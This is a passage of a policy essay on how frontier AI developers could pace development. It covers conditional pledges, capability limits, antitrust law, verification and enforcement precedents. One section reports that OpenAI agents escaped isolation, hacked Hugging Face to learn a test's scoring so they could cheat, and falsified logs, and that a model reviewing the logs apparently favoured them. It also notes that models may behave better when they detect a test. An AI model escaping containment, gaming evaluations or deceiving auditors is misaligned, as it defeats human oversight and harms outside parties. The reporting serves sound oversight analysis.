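The companies' staff went further than some of their employers. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They said intense competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down by itself.

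On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), tried to turn these statements into a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would take the first step without waiting for others, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The second step, limiting the rate of unchecked progress, would require other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third would also require authoritarian governments.

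In the earlier model, the first step raises p, the chance that a company is penalized for cheating. It is also the only step that one company can take alone. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Musk wrote that Amodei was "right". Hassabis also expressed support. None of the three said how much his company would slow down or when.

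### What one holdout does

Loupia (2026) noted a week later in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that Mark Zuckerberg was missing from the list of supporters. The two most important governments were unenthusiastic too. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

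Anthropic's condition fails if Meta carries on, assuming Meta counts as near the frontier, and Hassabis's fails if any company or country does. Neither has broken a promise by continuing to train models, and each can point to the other's progress as a reason. Six developers could all sincerely prefer a pause to a race and still never reach a pause.

The chance that every rival joins a pause falls as the number of rivals grows. If each rival has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them join is about 59% with five rivals and about 35% with ten.

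*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismissed Anthropic's June statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. This criticism is fair when the condition requires unanimity, but less fair to conditional pledges in general, since a developer can choose a condition that a single holdout cannot defeat. The Montreal Protocol took effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. A developer could similarly promise to pause once companies with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training had promised the same.

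The exact terms of the promise matter. Suppose each of six developers promises to delay its models by the average of the other five companies' delays. Five start at thirty days and the sixth refuses to wait. The five see an average of 24 days and cut their delay to match, then see an average of about 19, and keep cutting toward zero. If each had promised to match the median of the others instead, the five would see four delays of thirty days and one of zero, and would stay at thirty. The arrangement would survive a second holdout but not a third. Each developer would still have to decide that waiting was worth losing some customers to one or two competitors.

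Some developers have slowed down a little without any such condition. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large jump in ability.

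Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date and that the company decides for itself when the delay is over. It also pointed out that Anthropic kept releasing commercial models on schedule. Even so, small delays like these resemble Schelling's split gift, because the first mover gives up little and can see whether anyone follows. So far OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay are separate decisions, and neither company has said that it acted in return for the other's.

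State legislators in New York, Illinois and California sought something more formal. They called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, according to an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### A shared limit on capability

A joint limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely options, and the newest models' uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between about 2.2.

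The differences in perplexity look tiny, but Pachocki argued that large new abilities appeared as it fell, including the recent ones in mathematics and hacking. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better tool for monitoring a model's reasoning might be one milestone.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that shared standards would let progress continue without penalising the more cautious companies. Conditional pledges are meant to prevent the same penalty.

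They named no limit and no penalty for crossing one. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* reported that Reuters had already noted that Pachocki's essay did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that Altman suggested the companies could discuss perplexity as part of their work under the White House accord. Those discussions would include Meta and xAI but no Chinese developers.

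Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity was too weak a measure to use alone. It describes a model after pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing the pretraining figure. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally:

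| Model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expected companies to game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores in ways its developer never wanted.

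These are strong objections to perplexity as the only test, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. Pachocki also thinks the later stages draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. Recent history gives this view some support. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from later stages, but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also noted that companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into pieces differently and train on different data.

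Computing power is easier to compare but may be no better as a limit. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is below California's threshold for a frontier model.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at the company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This would be harder to game than a single number, but it would take longer to negotiate, and each extra measure would give a reluctant company another thing to dispute. As of early December, the two leading American developers both wanted a shared limit but disagreed about what it should measure.

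### What rivals may lawfully agree

Competition law could stop them even if they settled that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds automatically ("per se"), whatever their purpose, including agreements to limit output. A promise among rivals to stop developing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

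Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided that it was not.

The risk depends on how the developers arrange the slowdown. The table draws on Felstead, and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* for information sharing.

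| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Little |
| Rivals share signs of attacks, flaws in models and defences | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain |
| Rivals agree with one another to pause | High |
| A statute orders all of them to pause | Very low |

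Felstead pointed out that duties to notify, verification and penalties for defecting make a pause believable, but they are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists. A vague exchange of good intentions is safer in court but is a much weaker commitment.

Even that may bring a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the four named plaintiffs object to an agreement to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. They say an agreement would make their subscriptions worth less. Their evidence includes the public replies to Amodei on 12 September. This evidence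 looks thin because the replies contained no terms, but the companies still have to defend the case.

Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a pause had cost ten million subscribers a tenth of the $240 they each paid that year. The damages would be $240 million, or $720 million once tripled. A 5% chance of paying this would cost a developer $36 million on average. In the first example, where each unit was $10 million, this expected cost would raise the loss needed to make Tarn join from 2.8 units to 6.4.

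Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. FTC chairman Ferguson replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google and didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

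Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were talking about different things. A 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department already allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not cover agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

A developer could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched its programme for such requests in July 2026, but in August it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987, according to Lent and Schwartz's *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (2026). A favourable letter would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The antitrust agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have been some help, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and had not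 replaced them by summer 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. It requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason and, if they register, limits antitrust damages to actual losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection is incomplete. It advises that a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down.

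Encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust law the way a statute can. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus petrol, although they argued that the government had known and approved. A pause in AI development that developers agreed to informally at the White House could also be challenged under antitrust law.

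European law poses a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made a product worse for the public, a safety pause would aim to make AI safer. But the case shows that rivals can break competition law by agreeing how far to develop a technology, even if they never discuss prices.

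A statute requiring every developer to stop at a certain capability would bind the holdout too, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The companies are free to lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would restrain trade.

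## How anyone would know whether the promise is kept

A law ordering every developer to stop at the same capability would restrain a holdout only if somebody noticed that the developer had continued. Better checking also reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. In the earlier example, complying cost Tarn $30 million and inspectors wrongly penalised 5% of honest developers. Raising the chance of catching a cheat from 25% to 65% would cut the necessary penalty from $150 million to $50 million.

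Outsiders can count a developer's chips and watch its buildings without its permission, but they usually need its cooperation to learn how it tests its models, how it protects the model files and what it does with a model before release.

### Without the developer's help

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide in one place. An Nvidia H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The 23,000 H100s that could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would draw about 32 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. Satellite images show the cooling equipment and substation at such a site, and the power company knows how much electricity the site uses.

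This evidence can show whether a developer has kept a promise about how much computing power it has, but not one about how it uses that power. From outside, a building used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. A developer could also avoid attention by renting space in several ordinary data centres.

Sales records provide a separate count of chips because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues would combine these records with mandatory reporting, power data, intelligence and short-notice inspections. The count becomes less reliable as buyers resell, rent out or smuggle chips.

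Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it. Outsiders can check whether a promised safeguard is switched on, and if they find a serious flaw in an afternoon, the developer probably tested badly or not at all. They can't test models that the developer keeps to itself. A model might also behave better when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during laboratory tests, and was caught after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Testers of AI models should likewise work under ordinary conditions, using ordinary accounts and not identifying themselves as testers.

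Whistleblowers can reveal skipped tests, poor security and secret internal use of models, which satellites cannot detect. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But an employee has to know about a breach and be willing to risk their career to report it, so a developer can reduce the chance of exposure by telling few people and paying them well.

Intelligence agencies can in principle learn whether a developer is keeping its promise, even in a hostile country. But they seldom publish their evidence, so other governments have to trust their conclusions without seeing it. Most safety norms also call for developers to protect their models from foreign spies, which makes those developers harder for every foreign government to check.

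### With the developer's help

An auditor inside the company can check promises about testing, security and internal use by reading test records, interviewing staff and seeing who has access to the model's files. The developer could still mislead the auditor by writing records after the event or showing only its best-run team, so the auditor should choose which records to see and whom to interview.

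Outside evaluators go further by testing the model themselves before release, but their results depend on what the developer lets them see. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a legal minimum, quoted in *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators would get the developer's most capable models, an unredacted copy of its latest risk report and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish a review saying whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Apart from confidential information, they could generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

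A developer could give evaluators a safer model than the one it plans to sell. To guard against this, the evaluators can record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. That comparison also needs the developer's help, unless the developer publishes the weights.

Chips could keep records too. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that they occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later ask the developer for its training records, repeat small parts of the work and see whether the fingerprints matched. They could use this to check the size of a training run and what went into it. The method would fail if the developer tampered with the chips or used others that the inspectors didn't know about.

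### A computing limit, checked at one site and at ten

Suppose Tarn promises not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. It shows auditors a data centre with 20,000 H100s and says that its latest run took 60 days. At half their peak speed, as assumed earlier, the chips would have done about 5 × 10^25 operations, or about half the limit. At full speed, which real training runs don't reach, they would have done just over 10^26. The auditors would also have to check what numerical precision the chips used, because an H100 can work about twice as fast at lower precision.

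The auditors will find it harder to establish what the chips did for the rest of the year. At half speed, the chips could do about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for three runs at the limit. Tarn says they were serving customers, and the auditors can check that claim against its bills and against logs from a random sample of chips.

Tarn could also train a model to just below the limit, stop, and resume a month later under a new name. The promise should therefore count every operation that went into a model, including those used to train any earlier model it was built from. With these terms and honest records, the auditors could be fairly confident about whether Tarn had kept the promise.

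Brack, the unlicensed group from earlier, gives nobody access. It rents chips at ten sites through different companies. If coordinating the sites wastes a fifth of the computing, Brack needs about 29,000 chips to do 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 2,900 at each site. Each site draws about 4 megawatts, which is normal for a rented hall, and no landlord sees more than a tenth of the run.

Splitting the work also gives inspectors more places to find. Suppose they would have a 90% chance of discovering one large site but only a 10% chance of discovering each of ten small ones. If those chances are independent, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one small site. If each small site has only a 5% chance of being discovered, that falls to 40%.

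Finding one site might not be enough, because inspectors would see only about 10^25 operations there, well within the limit, and would have to connect it to the other nine. A lower threshold for reporting would solve this. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 operations, even though its ban starts at 10^24. Brack would exceed the reporting threshold about a thousandfold at every site, so inspectors could act on the first one they found.

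The drawback is that a single machine with eight H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a month, so inspectors might spend most of their time on universities and small companies. A reporting threshold of 10^24 would still cover each of Brack's sites and exempt most of these users, but it would be too high for an agreement that banned training at that level.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

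The July 2026 attack shows how long outsiders can wait for information even when a developer eventually cooperates. OpenAI was running a hacking test on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
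| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and pauses tests for repairs |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
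| 20 July | OpenAI connects the incident to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit reveals that OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times |

To its credit, OpenAI told the public within a day of connecting its agents to the break-in. But it had seen the first signs eight weeks earlier, and the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The company says the leaders handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July, and it accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. A promise to report incidents is therefore only as reliable as the developer's own monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its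 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of agents' written reasoning and of the tools they use.

OpenAI also let in two researchers from METR, the non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

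OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not remove that motive for breaking in again.

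The investigation had narrow terms. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose, which left out the events of May and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, and these did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators said the report noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

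Wijk and colleagues at first had two days on site and about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. Three people could not read about 1,300 records in six days, since many were millions of words long, so an OpenAI model did most of the reading. That model had itself played a small part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to favor the agents, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments. Auditors who depend on a developer's logs may therefore have to consider whether its models are honest, as well as its staff.

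A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI controlled the text and could refuse access next time. The investigators partly conceded the point. They stood by their findings but wrote that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The report is good evidence about the attack but weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose conduct was mostly outside its scope.

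Other incidents took longer to emerge. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and in September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public learned of the 80 or more losses of control only from the lawsuit in November. California's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena the month before, which may be how he obtained the number. IBTimes UK cautioned that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

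The number of incidents can't show whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers, and a company that looks harder for escapes will find more of them. If regulators treat a high count as proof of carelessness, developers will have a reason to stop looking. Regulators would do better to punish late or missing reports more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

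### The three dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied.

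OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said there was a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), added that OpenAI would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

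Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers say they never received the reasons in writing. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the next employee who deals with METR will probably share less, knowing that misjudging what to share could end their career. The three researchers expressed a similar fear in their open letter.

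An agreement on outside access could reduce this problem by listing what evaluators may see and making them responsible for protecting any secrets they receive. It could also require the developer to give the regulator written reasons before removing an employee who works with evaluators. The developer could still dismiss someone for a real leak, but it would have to say what the leak was.

### California's audit law

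California enacted SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day in September. MLex (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 covers a more select group, called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which requires the agency to consider whether an auditor has enough technical expertise and is free of the developer's control. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

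The law would therefore help to settle who counts as independent, a question the White House accord left open. But the accord's signatories are due to have outside evaluators a year before the law's criteria are ready. The law also doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement by the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Approved auditors must report to the state every year on their own methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at a developer.

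Earlier versions of the bill were stronger in some respects. The June version would have created a state commission to write safety standards for audits, but legislators removed that provision. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original bill would also have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not decide it. That is probably an improvement, because a presumption would have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient auditor.

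Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. A later statute that made audits compulsory could use the register and criteria from the start. For now, an outside developer can choose not to hire an auditor.

### Promises worth bargaining for

Some promises are very hard to check even with full cooperation. If Brack agrees to delete its model, inspectors can watch it erase every copy they know about, but nobody can prove that an engineer didn't keep another. Theft is similarly hard to rule out, because a thief who copies a model's files leaves the originals in place. A regulator can often replace such a promise with a narrower one.

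| Promise that is hard to check | What a regulator could ask for instead |
|---|---|
| To delete a dangerous model | Inspection of the developer's large computer clusters, where it would have to run the model at scale |
| To keep model files secure | Two attempts a year by an outside firm to steal them, with the results sent to the regulator |
| To test a model thoroughly | Delivery of the final model to a named evaluator thirty days before release |
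| Not to use a new model in its own research yet | Auditors on site who can read the logs of who uses the model |
| Not to pursue a forbidden line of research | A limit on the computing power available for experiments |

If nobody can check a promise, a regulator should assume that a developer it distrusts will keep the promise only while it is convenient. A regulator that reduces a fine in exchange for such a promise may get nothing in return. Even an honest developer gains little from making one, because it can't prove that it kept its word.

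Under this approach, the terms that are easiest to check may not be the ones that matter. Auditors could verify a limit of 10^26 operations fairly well, but a strong model can be trained with far fewer. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit needs to be low enough to catch dangerous models, and the regulator has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Cluster inspections would also miss a model small enough to run on a few machines.

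A promise that only insiders could check, such as a ban on secret internal use, may still be worth writing down, because an employee who sees the developer break it then has a specific violation to report. But the regulator should offer nothing in exchange for the promise.

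## Agreements backed by deposits, monitors and arbitration

Even when outsiders can check a promise, they need some way to punish a developer that breaks it. Governments and trade unions have made agreements with companies they distrusted in telecoms, clothing and social media. Some of these agreements held because the company had handed over money or let in a monitor. Others relied on arbitration, in which both sides agree in advance to obey a private tribunal.

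### ZTE's deposit

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran. It paid $892 million under a settlement with the US government, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018). The Commerce Department also drew up a seven-year order cutting ZTE off from American suppliers, but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

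ZTE had told the department that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it paid them bonuses, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2018) recounted. A monitor who reported to a federal judge was already in place, yet the lie came out only when the department asked for records and ZTE's lawyers admitted it. On 15 April 2018 the department activated the order. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, only had to notify ZTE and give it a chance to respond, not win a lawsuit.

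ZTE could not make its phones or network equipment without American chips, and in early May it announced its main operations had stopped. On 13 May President Trump said too many Chinese jobs had been lost and that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business.

The new settlement, signed in June 2018, cost ZTE another $1 billion. ZTE also had to put $400 million in escrow at a bank. The Commerce Department can take the deposit if ZTE breaks the agreement, and ZTE gets it back after ten years without violations, Malay Mail (2018) reported. The department lifted the ban in July, shortly after ZTE deposited the money, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

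ZTE replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it must also employ monitors who are chosen by the department and answer to it, and it must submit nine audit reports on its compliance with export law, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. It also faces a second suspended ban for the same period. FreightWaves' *Commerce lifts ZTE export ban* quotes Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, calling the ban, the deposit and the monitors "interlocking elements".

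The deposit was the most useful addition. Under the 2017 settlement, ZTE would owe a further $300 million if it broke the terms, but ZTE still held that money. When ZTE lied about bonuses, the department went straight to the ban. This nearly destroyed a company with about 75,000 employees, and the president began to undo the ban four weeks later. With $400 million already in an American bank, the department can punish a moderate breach without closing the company, so its threat is easier to believe.

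The ten years run until 2028, and the department is not known to have taken the deposit or activated the second ban. But in 2022 a federal judge found that ZTE had violated its criminal probation because of a former research director's alleged visa fraud, though the judge imposed no further penalty. The monitors report to the department, not the public, so outsiders can't tell how well ZTE has complied with the settlement.

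An AI regulator could copy most of this. The closest arrangement at a frontier developer is voluntary. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in November 2026 the company let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, begin work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI chose these assessors itself, whereas ZTE had to accept the government's.

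The deposit would have to be much larger than ZTE's $400 million, which was a little over 2% of ZTE's annual revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $400 million in less than four days, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The same share of OpenAI's current annual revenue rate, about $50 billion, would be around $1.2 billion.

### The Bangladesh Accord

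In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. The brands did not own the factories, and few had many assets a Bangladeshi court could seize. But two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, used the brands' fear for their reputations to get them to sign a contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries joined the Accord, which covered more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), a law firm that represented the unions.

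Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out repairs by a deadline, and had to negotiate prices that let the suppliers afford the work. If a factory refused, the brands it supplied had to stop buying from it.

A union that thought a brand was cheating first complained to a committee of union and brand representatives, chaired by someone from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then appeal to arbitration in The Hague, as The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* explains. No brand paid a deposit. The unions relied instead on the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce an arbitration award made in another member country.

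In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands. According to IndustriALL, they alleged that the brands had not made suppliers meet the deadlines or negotiated workable terms. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled in January 2018 and agreed to pay $2.3 million, which IndustriALL said would help more than 150 factories. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) announced the end of both cases without naming either brand.

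That comes to about $15,000 a factory at most, while common estimates put the cost of repairing one at $250,000 or more. A brand that bought only part of a factory's output would not have owed the whole cost, but the settlement still left others to pay most of it. The settlement may have done more good as a warning to other brands, although keeping the names secret weakened that warning.

By the time the first Accord expired in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards its inspectors had found, though only a small minority had finished every repair. Most of the original deadlines had passed years earlier, but the repairs were still a large improvement in an industry where inspections had often achieved nothing. Inspectors working for Western brands had visited factories in Rana Plaza before the building collapsed.

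Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies had refused to join the Bangladesh Accord because they disliked the legal liability. They set up a voluntary scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories and set deadlines but gave unions no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, slightly more than the Accord's published figure.

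This is some evidence that arbitration did not make the difference, but the two schemes are hard to compare. The Alliance covered fewer than half as many factories as the Accord, and many of those also supplied Accord brands, so both schemes could claim the same repairs. The Alliance's members also knew that journalists would compare them with the Accord. Under either scheme, a factory that refused to make repairs could lose its customers, and that threat was probably the main reason the repairs got done. Arbitration was meant to stop the brands from quietly dropping out when the repairs became expensive.

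Customers of AI developers, such as hospitals, banks and cloud companies, could make a similar agreement. They could sign a contract to buy only from developers that admit inspectors, and give a safety organisation the right to take any customer that broke the contract to arbitration. This would affect outside developers even if they signed nothing. The customers would need legal advice first, because competition law restricts joint boycotts as well as agreements between rivals.

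Arbitration would also help with a developer that does sign but has its assets abroad. China has joined the New York Convention, so an arbitration award against a Chinese developer would be easier to enforce there than an American court's judgment. A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce the award on grounds of public policy, and might be inclined to if the developer was important to the government.

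The Accord also needed the host country's permission to operate. In 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close, and after a long dispute a new local body, run jointly by factory owners, brands and unions, took over the inspections in 2020. A government that wanted to protect its AI developer could likewise expel inspectors.

### G42's assurances to Microsoft

G42, an AI developer in Abu Dhabi, needed a large supply of advanced American chips, which it could get only with the US government's permission. Its chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, and US officials worried about its links with Chinese companies such as Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, after G42 gave assurances about how it would use and protect the technology.

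Microsoft (2024) described the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as a "first-of-its-kind binding agreement". In it, G42 and Microsoft promised to obey American and international rules on trade and security and to develop AI responsibly. The name is misleading, because the parties are the two companies, and the American and Emirati governments only advised on it.

Under its deal with Microsoft, G42 is known to have agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that the company could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, which would let it pursue G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts. The text of the deal is not public, so outsiders cannot say how large the penalties are, what exactly would trigger them, or who inspects G42's data centres.

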